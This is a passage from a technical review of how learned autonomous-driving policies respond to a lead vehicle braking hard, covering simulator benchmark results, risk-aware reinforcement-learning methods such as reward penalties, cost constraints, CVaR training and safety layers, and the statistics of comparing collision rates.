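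Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert to ignore road users outside the policy's view, to brake near visible hazards even without a predicted collision, and to drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. They then retrained an existing policy, TransFuser++, on the same amount of data. On routes of about 2 km, its driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's performance stayed about the same. On the 150 m routes of Bench2Drive, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. These scores cover all kinds of traffic situations, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from better braking behind a lead vehicle.

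### AlpaSim: slow and stopped vehicles

Hiratsuka and colleagues tested their policy on 150 AlpaSim scenes, running each scene twice. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise, its score depends on progress. The basic version averaged 0.48 out of 1, and at-fault collisions accounted for just over half of the lost score. The final version, which uses a learned filter to focus on the relevant parts of the image, averaged 0.52, and at-fault collisions accounted for slightly under half of the lost score.

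Most of these collisions were with slower or stationary vehicles ahead. The basic version had 90 front collisions, and the ego vehicle's median speed at impact was 11.6 m/s. In 39% of these collisions, the nearest vehicle ahead was moving at less than 1 m/s, and in 68%, the last plan before impact contained no slowing. With the filter, there were 77 front collisions, and the last plan contained no slowing in 64% of them.

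These scenes did not test sudden braking. A vehicle that is stationary at impact may have stopped long before or only a moment earlier, and the results do not distinguish the two cases. A car travelling at 12 m/s needs only 12 m to stop at 6 m/s², so if the vehicle had been stationary for some time, the policy had time to brake but did not start. A slow reaction is an unlikely explanation in that case.

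The camera images usually contained enough information to prevent the collision. Hiratsuka and colleagues added a rule-based emergency brake that detects vehicles through the same front camera and intervenes when the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s². The average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11. The true benefit may be smaller, because they tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes. The average number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind also rose, from 15 to 24. An earlier, more sensitive setting would have triggered at least a second before 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked needlessly in 29 of 46 collision-free runs.

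Other policies in AlpaSim failed more often at steering than at braking. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and compared it with several published policies on 433 scenes. The table shows how many scenes scored zero for each of two causes.

| Policy | Trained by driving in the simulator | Left the road or route | Front collision |
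|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 236 | 65 |
| AutoVLA | No | 189 | 50 |
| DrivoR | No | 140 | 55 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 127 | 36 |
| Original openpilot | No | 132 | 38 |
| Challenge organisers' model | Yes | 29 | 31 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Lao Siji without its lead-vehicle rule | Yes | 19 | 76 |

Scoring stops at the first failure, so a policy that leaves the road early may never reach the vehicle it would have hit. The front-collision counts for the policies that often left the road could therefore understate how badly they brake.

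The last two rows compare the same learned policy with and without a rule that limits its speed according to the estimated position and motion of the vehicle ahead. Removing the rule raised the number of scenes with a front collision from 15 to 76. As with Hiratsuka and colleagues' emergency brake, the system had useful information about the vehicle ahead, but its learned plan did not slow the car enough. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also adds a safeguard to a learned planner in the same challenge, using object detection to discard trajectories likely to end in a collision.

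However, Gao and colleagues did not try to teach their policy to brake. They trained it on situations it had reached itself, a standard remedy for compounding error, but the corrections were for steering. The average score rose from 0.77 to 0.91, while the number of scenes with front collisions stayed at 15. They leave open whether similar training could improve braking. The organisers' model had 31 front collisions without a lead-vehicle rule, so a learned policy can have far fewer than 76 without such a rule.

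Few of Lao Siji's remaining collisions resemble a lead vehicle braking in its lane. The policy had 44 front collisions over three training runs, many with crossing traffic or with vehicles stopped in a right turn. Where timing could be compared, the policy was usually ahead of the recorded human driver, by a median of 2.0 s. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so arriving early can create conflicts that the human driver never faced.

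### CARLA: current policies and a lead vehicle that brakes hard

The strongest of these policies in CARLA is TransFuser v6, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on a larger set of demonstrations from their revised expert. It completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 67.3% for TransFuser++ and 96.6% for the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between TransFuser v6 and the expert largely to the limits of imitation, such as compounding error.

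Scores like these are partly due to familiarity with the roads. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) notes that policies have already seen Bench2Drive's towns in training. On a separate benchmark with routes averaging 12 km, TransFuser v6 scored 14.7 out of 100 when its training included the test town and 4.0 when it did not.

Wang and colleagues report results on the 60 routes for Bench2Drive's "Emergency Brake" skill, five of which have vehicles ahead that brake hard. TransFuser++ succeeded on 47 routes and DIVA on 54. When DIVA's planner used the conventional controller from TransFuser++, it also succeeded on 47, so the gain came from DIVA's learned controller. That controller receives information about the scene as well as the planned path, so it may brake earlier than the plan requires. It also operates the pedals more smoothly, and the comparison does not separate the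 two effects.

*From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) tested another learned policy on 400 m CARLA routes, each built around one event, and reported satisfactory route completion in every scenario. But a car in CARLA can hit another vehicle and still complete its route, so route completion does not show that the policy braked in time.

More direct evidence comes from a single route on which Wang and colleagues compared the controllers behind a lead vehicle that braked hard. The standard TransFuser++ stopped and set off again repeatedly, while DIVA did so only once. Every controller scored 100 on this route and on the other five in the smoothness comparison, so the example does not show how often these policies fail behind a hard-braking vehicle.

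## How risk is built into a learned policy

Designers can add an estimate of danger to a learned policy's inputs, its reward, a constraint on its training or the objective it maximises. They can also use the estimate to trigger a separate safety layer that overrides the policy. Some of these methods make the vehicle keep a longer gap before the lead vehicle brakes, while others only make it react faster.

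### Risk as an input

In *Risk-aware controller for autonomous vehicles using model-based collision prediction and reinforcement learning* (2023), Candela, Doustaly and colleagues describe the situation to a policy using the output of a collision-prediction model, which combines vehicle dynamics with Gaussian processes. They report fewer collisions and better handling of harsh braking.

A Gaussian process predicts a whole curve, such as another car's position over the next few seconds, with a margin of error at every moment. *Intent-Aware Probabilistic Trajectory Estimation for Collision Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Patterson, Lakshmanan and Hovakimyan, 2019) uses a Gaussian process to predict a moving obstacle's path in five steps.

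1. The designer chooses a kernel, a function $k(t,t')$ that sets how closely the positions at two moments are related. Theirs suits an object that moves by speeding up and slowing down.
2. The ego vehicle measures the obstacle's position and speed at several recent moments.
3. The designer adds an "intention", a guess at the obstacle's position and speed at some future moment. It has its own margin of error, and it stops the uncertainty from growing without limit.
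4. A formula combines the kernel, the measurements and the intention into an expected position and a standard deviation for every moment in between.
5. The ego vehicle checks whether its planned path comes too close to the region within two standard deviations of the expected position.

The formula in step 4 is

$$\mu(t) = \mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\left(K+\Sigma^2\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(t)=k(t,t)-\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\left(K+\Sigma^2\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t.$$

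Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the measurements and $\Sigma^2$ is their noise. $K$ holds the kernel's values between the measurement times, and $\mathbf{k}_t$ holds its values between those times and time $t$. The expected position $\mu(t)$ is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance $\sigma^2(t)$ starts at a value set by the kernel and falls as measurements come in.

With fixed kernel settings, the variance does not depend on the measured values $\mathbf{y}$, so the margin of error is the same whether the lead vehicle has just held its speed or has just started to brake at 8 m/s². Braking changes only the expected position.

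The assumed intention can also mislead the prediction. Patterson and colleagues treat it as known and fixed, and they tested the method on an obstacle that overtook the ego vehicle and on one that crossed its path. If they assumed that a lead vehicle intended to keep driving at 25 m/s, this would pull the prediction towards steady driving even after the vehicle had begun to stop. In *Learning Probabilistic Intersection Traffic Models for Trajectory Prediction*, Patterson, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2020) instead learn typical behaviour from data. They group recorded paths through an intersection, fit a Gaussian process to each group, and use the first part of a new vehicle's path to match it to a group, so sudden stops would need their own group.

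### From predicted positions to a collision probability

The more two cars' predicted positions overlap, the greater the danger at that moment. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) measures the overlap as

$$\int f_{\text{ego}}(x)\,f_{\text{other}}(x)\,dx,$$

where each $f$ is the bell curve of one vehicle's possible positions. Strictly, this is a probability density for the two centres coinciding, and it can exceed 1 when both positions are known precisely. Turning it into a probability requires the size of the vehicles as well.

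For two cars in one lane, the calculation reduces to the chance that the gap has closed. Suppose that the ego vehicle holds its speed and knows the present gap $g$ and closing speed $\Delta v$ exactly. Without an intention, the kernel of Patterson and colleagues implies that the lead vehicle's speed drifts at random around its present value. The chance that the gap has closed $s$ seconds from now is then

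$$P(s) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g-\Delta v\,s}{\sigma_s}\right), \qquad \sigma_s = \theta\sqrt{\frac{s^3}{3}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta$ sets how much the speed drifts. The table takes $\theta = 1$, so that the speed typically changes by about 1 m/s in the first second. Both cars start at 25 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle can also brake at 8 m/s², it must start within 0.6 s to avoid a collision.

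| Time since the lead vehicle began to brake | Chance that the gap closes by 2 s ahead | Chance that the gap closes by 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.25 s | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 s | 0.01% | 25% |
| 0.6 s | 0.8% | 61% |
| 0.75 s | 32% | 96% |
| 1.0 s | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With the two-second prediction, the risk is still below 1% at the last moment when braking can prevent the crash. The three-second prediction gives a usable warning, but it would also warn more often about mild braking that soon ends. Neither prediction indicates danger beforehand, so this input would give a policy no reason to stay more than 15 m behind the vehicle ahead.

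Each of these probabilities applies to a single moment. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) points out that most of the overlap comes from paths on which the cars have already hit each other. The overlap can therefore peak after the actual collision, too late to be useful. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) instead adds up the rate of new collisions over a period to get the chance of a collision within that period.

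Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, combine the overlap probabilities $P_k$ from successive moments as

$$P_{\text{col}} = 1-\prod_k (1-P_k).$$

This formula is exact only if the moments are independent. If the same 20% of possible futures produce an overlap at each of five moments, the true chance of a collision is 20%, but the formula gives 67%.

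### A collision probability learned from crashes

CollisionPro estimates collision risk without explicitly predicting the other car's path. In *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024) trained a neural network to take a series of three overhead views of the traffic and estimate the chance of a collision within 0.1 s, 0.2 s and so on up to 2 s.

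The training relies on a simple relationship between these estimates. The chance of crashing within the next 2 s is the chance of crashing in the next 0.1 s, plus the chance of getting through that step and crashing in the 1.9 s that follow. Let $p_i(t)$ be the estimate for the next $i$ steps. In its simplest form, training moves each estimate towards a target:

$$p_i(t)\;\longrightarrow\; r_{t+1}+p_{i-1}(t+1).$$

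The term $r_{t+1}$ is 1 if the car crashes in the next step and 0 otherwise. The second term is zero after a crash. The network can therefore learn about longer periods from its own estimates for shorter ones, which makes better use of a small number of crashes.

Steinecker and colleagues generated 2,000 drives in CARLA, of which 744 ended in a collision. The other vehicles often sped, ignored traffic lights or followed too closely. With a 20% alarm threshold, the network flagged 98% of 50 new collisions in the last 0.4 s before impact, but only 50% between 1.2 and 1.6 s before impact and 38% between 1.6 and 2 s before. With a threshold of about 0.6%, it flagged 98% between 1.6 and 2 s before impact.

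They give no rate of false alarms, arguing that a low probability is not wrong just because no crash follows. That is true, but an engineer who wants the car to brake at 0.6% still needs to know how often it would brake unnecessarily. The car must also brake in time. In the 15 m example, an ego vehicle that never braked would hit the lead vehicle after about 1.9 s, so the last chance to brake comes 1.3 s before impact. CollisionPro's 20% threshold caught only half of its collisions around that time, though these collisions were of many kinds and happened in town traffic.

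The estimates also depend on the driving behaviour that produced the data. If a new policy brakes earlier than the original one, the old probabilities are too high and the network has to learn them again. Steinecker and colleagues propose building CollisionPro into a reinforcement-learning agent but have not yet done so.

A policy can learn to ignore any risk input if the reward still favours following closely, because the input does not change what is rewarded. In a simulator that already supplies exact positions and speeds, the input may add no new information, but it saves the network from having to learn which combinations of gap and speed are dangerous. This helps most when training includes few examples.

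### Penalties in the reward

A penalty for dangerous states can teach the policy to avoid them before any crash. In the earlier example, the policy gained 25 points by closing the gap to 15 m in a 20 s run, and it was penalized only for a crash, which happened in one run in 1,000. If the reward also deducted 3 points for each second spent too close, the policy would lose 30 points for ten seconds at 15 m, more than the 25 it gained. The policy also receives this signal in every run, so it can learn to keep its distance without experiencing the rare crash.

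When the penalty takes effect depends on what it measures. A penalty for short headway or for breaching the RSS safe distance applies before the lead vehicle brakes. A time-to-collision penalty discourages closing in on the lead vehicle, but no longer applies once the speeds match.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, turn the RSS distance into a smooth penalty. For a vehicle directly ahead, it is

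$$\text{penalty}=\left[1+\left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^4\right]^{-4},$$

where $g$ is the gap and $r$ is the RSS distance. They assume that the lead vehicle may brake at 8 m/s², while the ego vehicle responds after 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s². The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the RSS distance and 0.06 at the full distance. A second penalty covers closeness regardless of speed.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 6 m/s, the top speed in the study, and the gap between them is exactly the RSS distance of 7.4 m. The lead vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second. The gap shrinks by 1 m, but the RSS distance rises to 9.4 m because the lead vehicle now needs less road to stop, and the penalty increases from 0.06 to 0.46. The policy therefore has a mild incentive to keep its distance beforehand and a strong one to slow down once the braking starts.

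They also made the penalty for a crash depend on speed:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right).$$

When the crash penalty increases with impact speed instead of being fixed, any reduction in impact speed lowers the penalty, so the policy can improve gradually from late, weak braking towards a full stop.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. Averaged over three traffic densities, adding the risk penalties cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 51% to 30%. The "21%" reduction in their abstract matches this drop in percentage points, a relative fall of about 42%. But the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.1% to 9.7%, so successful runs increased by only 12 points, from 49% to 61%. They describe the rise as a trade-off between keeping safe distances and completing the route.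 The policy may also have learned to swerve away from vehicles it should have braked for, which would explain part of the rise.

Reward terms can interact in other unwanted ways. In one example, an obstacle blocks the road and the reward deducts points for every moment of waiting. The deductions eventually exceed the penalty for a crash, so the policy with the highest reward drives into the obstacle. The same could happen behind a stopped lead vehicle.

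The learning algorithm matters as well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, raised the penalty for risky events from 1 to 200 points on a simulated racing track with obstacles but no lead vehicle. In 1,000 test runs, the number of times the car left the track fell from 721 to 5 with the PPO algorithm, but only from 771 to 769 with DDPG. With DQN, it was zero under both penalties. The researchers also increased the reward for exploring and allowed longer training runs, so the improvement with PPO may not be due to the penalty alone.

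### A cap on expected cost

With a penalty, the designer has to guess a weight and then find out how much danger the resulting policy accepts. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable amount of danger directly. The policy maximises its expected reward $J_R$ while keeping its expected cost $J_C$, such as the number of crashes or near misses per run, at or below a cap $b$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b.$$

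A common way to enforce the cap is to maximise $J_R-\lambda(J_C-b)$ and adjust the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-b)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The multiplier acts as a penalty weight. It rises while the policy exceeds the cap, which makes danger more expensive, and falls when the policy is safer than required.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage. A "safe critic", a network trained alongside the policy, estimates the future cost of each action. If the estimate for the chosen action exceeds 0.05, the algorithm adjusts the action in small steps until the estimate falls below that limit or it reaches 50 steps. The adjustment is designed to stay close to the original action, so in car-following it might turn gentle braking into firmer braking.

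The tests covered left turns, right turns and straight crossings at a simulated intersection in highway-env. All versions start from SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The collision rates include runs in which the car left the road.

| Version | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| SAC alone | 15.2% |
| SAC with a closeness penalty in the reward | 13.7% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 12.6% |
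| Multiplier and action correction | 7.6% |
| Attention network, no risk component | 4.3% |
| Attention network, multiplier and action correction | 1.6% |

The attention network changes how the policy processes the scene, allowing it to handle any number of surrounding vehicles in any order. On its own, it reduced collisions more than the risk component did. Among the versions without it, most of the improvement came with the action correction, while the multiplier alone did little better than the simple penalty. These differences may not carry over to a braking lead vehicle, since better processing of crowded scenes is less useful when only one vehicle is relevant.

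The cost is based on a prediction that every other vehicle will keep its current speed and rate of turn. Half a second after a lead vehicle 15 m ahead starts to brake at 8 m/s², this prediction places the collision about three seconds away, even with the enlarged vehicle outlines that Leng and colleagues use. A prediction that doesn't extend that far would produce no cost. The safe critic could still learn to predict danger earlier, because it learns from costs that arise later in the same run, but only if lead vehicles brake hard often enough during training.

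An expected cost is also an average, so a cap on it allows rare crashes. If each crash has a cost of 1, a cap of 0.05 allows an average of one crash in 20 runs. The policy in the earlier example, which followed at 15 m and crashed once in 1,000 runs, would easily meet that cap, and the multiplier would fall to zero.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Training with conditional value at risk (CVaR) maximises the average result over the worst few per cent of cases, rather than over all cases. Suppose that following closely earns 10 points in 98 of 100 episodes and loses 100 points in the other two, when the lead vehicle brakes hard, while keeping a longer distance always earns 7.5. Following closely has the higher overall average, at 7.8 points, but CVaR training favours the longer distance because it avoids the large losses.

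| | Close following | Distant following |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 episodes | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Average of the worst five | −34 | 7.5 |

The worst five episodes of close following are the two crashes and three ordinary episodes, so their average is $(-200+30)/5=-34$. A policy that maximises the overall average follows closely, and one that maximises the CVaR at 5% keeps its distance.

To calculate this, the policy needs the whole range of possible results for each action, while an ordinary Q-function estimates only the average. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates that range, often as a set of quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the result that 5% of cases fall below. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile at level $u$, then

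$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, a network can estimate the CVaR at 5% by averaging the lowest five, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Training uses an asymmetric loss for each quantile. At the 5% level, the loss penalizes an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the estimate down to a result that the car beats 95% of the time.

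This objective also favours earlier braking when the lead vehicle starts to slow. For example, say the ego vehicle loses 4 points if it brakes at once and has a 3% chance of losing 100 if it waits. Waiting loses 3 points on average, so an ordinary policy waits. Over the worst 5% of cases, waiting loses an average of 60 points, so the CVaR policy brakes, even though braking is unnecessary in 97 cases out of 100.

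However, CVaR can also favour close following if the danger is rare enough. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes hard in one episode in 1,000 instead of two in 100. The worst 5% then consists almost entirely of ordinary episodes, and its average for close following is 7.8, again better than 7.5. Averaging only the worst 1% lowers the figure for close following to −1, so keeping more distance is again preferred. But the estimate can reflect the rare event only if training includes it, and a sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no crash.

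If the reward counts distance travelled, the lowest-scoring 5% of episodes could also be those spent in traffic jams rather than those with crashes. The policy would then mainly learn to avoid slow traffic, and might even follow the vehicle ahead more closely to gain a few metres.

### A safety layer that takes over

A safety layer can act on a predicted risk instead of the RSS distance. If the predicted risk $\rho(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ exceeds a limit $\ell$, the layer replaces the action with the nearest acceptable one:

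$$a_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{a}\,\|a-a_{\text{policy}}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(s,a)\le \ell.$$

If no action meets the limit, the layer needs a fallback, such as full braking. Leng and colleagues' action correction is a learned version of this.

A low limit makes the layer interfere in ordinary driving, and a high one makes it act too late. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving Based on Data-Driven Risk Quantification Model* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts the limit according to a learned risk score. The score comes from a second driving policy, which chooses how far ahead in time to plan. A short planning horizon indicates high risk, on the theory that human drivers also concentrate on the next few moments when other vehicles are close. For sudden braking, this works only if the second policy has learned to shorten its horizon when the lead vehicle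 slows.

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, check whole policies before running them on the real system. They fit a Gaussian process to the system's dynamics, use it to calculate the probability that a policy will break a safety constraint, and run only the policies they judge safe. This reduces danger during training, but the calculation is only as accurate as the dynamics model.

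Wang and colleagues combine a worst-case check with a learned prediction. The first stage looks up whether the other vehicle could force a collision no matter what the ego vehicle did. If not, the situation is safe and the check ends. Otherwise, a neural network predicts the other vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle must act if the collision probability exceeds a chosen threshold, 5% in their examples.

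The order of the two stages matters when the lead vehicle brakes. The worst-case check comes first and can classify a situation as safe, but it cannot trigger braking on its own. At a short following distance, it finds that a collision is possible. The learned model then predicts that the lead vehicle will keep driving normally and gives a collision probability close to zero, so the system raises no alarm.

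### What others will do and what the model does not know

A lead vehicle approaching an amber light may stop or continue. A predictor trained on thousands of amber lights can estimate the probability of each outcome well, but more data will not show what this particular driver will do. This uncertainty about the world is often called *aleatoric*. A predictor trained without any examples of a car braking at 8 m/s² lacks data on what usually happens next. This ignorance is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and suitable data would reduce it.

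One way to measure the model's ignorance is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree on familiar situations and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If network $j$ predicts a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\text{average of }\sigma_j^2}_{\text{what others will do}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }\mu_j}_{\text{the model's ignorance}}.$$

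Suppose five networks predict the lead vehicle's speed one second ahead, each with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. In steady traffic all five predict 25 m/s, so the variance between their predictions is zero. When the vehicle brakes unusually hard, they predict 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 m/s. The variance between the predictions is then 8 and each network's own variance is still 1, so the total standard deviation is 3 m/s, mostly from disagreement. A safety layer can hand control to a rule-based controller when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The same method works with several Q-functions, whose disagreement is about how good the policy's own action is.

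When the lead vehicle brakes suddenly, disagreement between the networks can trigger the fallback controller too late. If the training data often included steady driving 15 m behind another car, the networks' predictions agree until the lead vehicle brakes. The disagreement may then speed up the reaction, but it does not lengthen the gap beforehand, so the fallback controller may take over with too little room to stop. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

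The variance of a Gaussian process can also reflect a lack of relevant training data, but only with suitable inputs. If the inputs are the gap and speeds, the variance grows for combinations unlike those in the training data. In the method of Patterson and colleagues, the input is time, so the variance grows as the prediction extends further into the future and does not depend on how unusual the braking is.

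Wang and colleagues give the predicted accelerations several possible widths and keep reweighting them by how well each explains the vehicle's latest movements. If the vehicle does something unexpected, the prediction widens. In one simulated cut-in that ended in a crash, the estimated collision probability 2.6 s before impact was 20% with this adjustment and 10% without it. In a similar event with no crash, the highest estimate was 3% with the adjustment and 16% without it. In the recorded drives they show, the weight moved to the narrowest width, so the benefit there came from greater confidence in a good predictor. They did not test a lead vehicle that brakes hard in its own lane.

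### Braking that the risk model has never seen

Wang and colleagues trained their predictor on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways that contains no safety-critical events. The predictor's average position error two seconds ahead was under 0.4 m. A lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² for two seconds ends up 16 m behind where it would have been at a steady speed. Their calculation considers only accelerations between −5 and 3 m/s², so it gives braking at 8 m/s² zero probability, however wide the prediction is.

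A Gaussian process has no such cut-off, but the result is similar. In the earlier example, the lead vehicle's predicted position two seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 1.6 m, so full braking would put the vehicle nearly ten standard deviations behind its expected position. The model gives this a probability of less than one in $10^{22}$. If a driver brakes like that even once in a million kilometres, the model underestimates the probability by many orders of magnitude.

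The error affects all five methods when they rely on such a model. The risk input stays close to zero, the reward applies no penalty, and the expected cost remains below its cap. CVaR averages the worst outcomes in the model's predictions, which do not include the crash. The safety layer does not act until the lead vehicle has already slowed. The RSS penalty avoids the error because the designer assumes that the lead vehicle may brake at 8 m/s², however rarely drivers brake that hard.

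An engineer could add full braking to the model as a low-probability event, but the collision risk may still fall below the policy's threshold. Suppose the lead vehicle has a one in 10,000 chance of braking fully in the next three seconds, and the ego vehicle is following so closely that it would then crash. The collision probability is 0.01%, far below a 5% threshold. *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) notes that risk traditionally means the expected likelihood of an undesirable outcome. That definition leaves out how bad the outcome would be. With a crash penalty of 10,000 points, the same 0.01% chance is an expected loss of 1 point every three seconds, which after 75 seconds would cancel the 25 points gained by closing the gap.

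The other remedy is to put more emergencies into the training data. CollisionPro's training sampled crash-related moments ten times as often as other moments and gave each a tenth of the weight to keep the estimated probabilities unbiased. This makes better use of the crashes in the data but adds no new kinds of crash. Steinecker and colleagues also suggest training in deliberately dangerous traffic, but acknowledge that the network may then overestimate the risk in normal driving. In car-following, an overestimate leads to longer gaps and more needless braking.

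## Whether risk-aware policies collide less when the vehicle ahead brakes hard

The most direct test is in *Risk-aware controller for autonomous vehicles using model-based collision prediction and reinforcement learning*. Candela, Doustaly and colleagues gave a learned policy the output of a collision-prediction model and tested it in a simulator with existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their abstract reports that average collision rates fell by 15%, that the vehicles became more robust to sudden harsh braking, and that the risk-aware approach was safer and faster than IDM.

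The 15% is an average collision rate, and the abstract gives no figure for the improvement under harsh braking. Candela Garza's doctoral thesis, *Risk-aware and robust decision making for autonomous vehicles with reinforcement learning*, includes the same method and also lists the two findings separately. It attributes the 15% to risk awareness and presents the better performance than IDM as a further result, so the 15% probably compares learned policies with and without the risk model.

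"More robust" could mean fewer collisions under harsh braking or a smaller rise in collisions from ordinary traffic to harsh braking. For example, a policy whose collision rate rises from 9% to 10% has a smaller rise than one that goes from 2% to 8%, but it collides more often under harsh braking.

The learned policy drove faster than IDM, which suggests that it was not safer merely because it drove slowly. It could still have kept a longer following distance, which need not lower the average speed. The strength of this evidence also depends on the delay, braking limit and headway that the experimenters gave IDM.

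The 15% could be a relative reduction or, like the 21% reported by Abouelazm and colleagues, a drop in percentage points. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025) reports that a learned emergency-braking strategy from a different study, by Fu and colleagues, also reduced collisions by 15% when the lead vehicle braked suddenly or changed lanes.

### How many runs a comparison needs

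A relative reduction of 15% could take a collision rate from 10% to 8.5%, while a drop of 15 points could take it from 30% to 15%. The smaller difference is much harder to detect. To tell two collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, an experimenter needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs with each controller. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give the test a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power).

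| Collision rates to tell apart | Runs needed per controller |
|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 120 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 8.5% | 5,850 |
| 2% and 1.7% | 32,000 |

For a claim about harsh braking, only runs in which the lead vehicle brakes hard count towards these totals. If one run in 25 contains an emergency stop, collecting 5,850 emergency stops takes about 146,000 runs.

Experimenters can use fewer emergencies if they give both controllers the same ones. In the best case, the better controller crashes only where the other one also crashes. Around 500 shared emergencies are then enough to tell a 10% crash rate from an 8.5% one, because runs that end the same way for both controllers no longer add noise to the comparison.

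Collisions that no controller could avoid make a relative improvement look smaller. Suppose a collision is unavoidable in 20 of 100 test cases, and one controller crashes in 30 cases and the other in 25. The overall reduction is 17%, but crashes in the avoidable cases fall by half, from ten to five. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies all leave out the unavoidable cases or all report how many there were.

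Researchers also train several policies with each method and report the spread in their results, because reinforcement learning usually produces a somewhat different policy from each random seed. Testing one policy, even ten thousand times, doesn't show how much the method's results vary between training runs.

### CVaR training behind a lead vehicle that sometimes makes an emergency stop

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to follow an erratic lead vehicle as closely as possible for 30 s without hitting it. The lead vehicle picks a new action at random every 1.5 s, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so about one episode in 25 contains an emergency stop. The following vehicle sees the lead vehicle 0.7 s late and chooses an action every 0.5 s, so it takes 0.7 to 1.2 s to respond. This is much closer to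 a real car's response time than the single time step that many simulations use.

The study compared three ways of training a driving policy. The first maximised average reward. The second, a standard CVaR method, ran batches of 400 episodes and updated the policy using only the worst 1% of each batch, which is four episodes. The third, the study's own method, CeSoR, also aims to improve the worst 1%, but it starts by using all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also makes the lead vehicle turn and brake hard more often during training, and weights the episodes to correct for this higher frequency.

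CeSoR's average loss over the worst 1% of test episodes was 28% lower than the baselines'. It kept a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, accelerated and braked less often, and avoided the rare crashes that the ordinary policy had. The standard CVaR policy failed to learn sensible driving and scored worse than the ordinary policy even on CVaR, the measure it was trained to optimize.

A maze experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. The maze has a short route, where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, and a longer free route. The standard CVaR method tried the longer route in up to half of its practice episodes. Those episodes never ranked among the worst 5%, so the method discarded them and never learned that the longer route was better. Neither of CeSoR's two changes alone solved this problem in the maze.

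The driving result is good evidence that a CVaR objective can make a policy more careful behind a vehicle that may brake hard. But the 28% refers to cost, which includes leaving the lane and falling too far behind as well as collisions, so it does not mean 28% fewer collisions. Much of the benefit seems to come from the longer following distance, and the main driving comparison does not include a rule-based controller set to follow at the same distance.

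CeSoR was also trained on more emergency stops than the other policies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of risk-awareness from the effect of that extra experience. Lack of experience is still unlikely to fully explain the ordinary policy's crashes, because its 200,000 training episodes would have included several thousand with an emergency stop.

Emergency stops are also frequent enough in this test to suit the chosen objective. They occur in about 4% of episodes and the objective covers the worst 1%, so they can fill the whole tail. If they were much rarer, they could fill only part of it.

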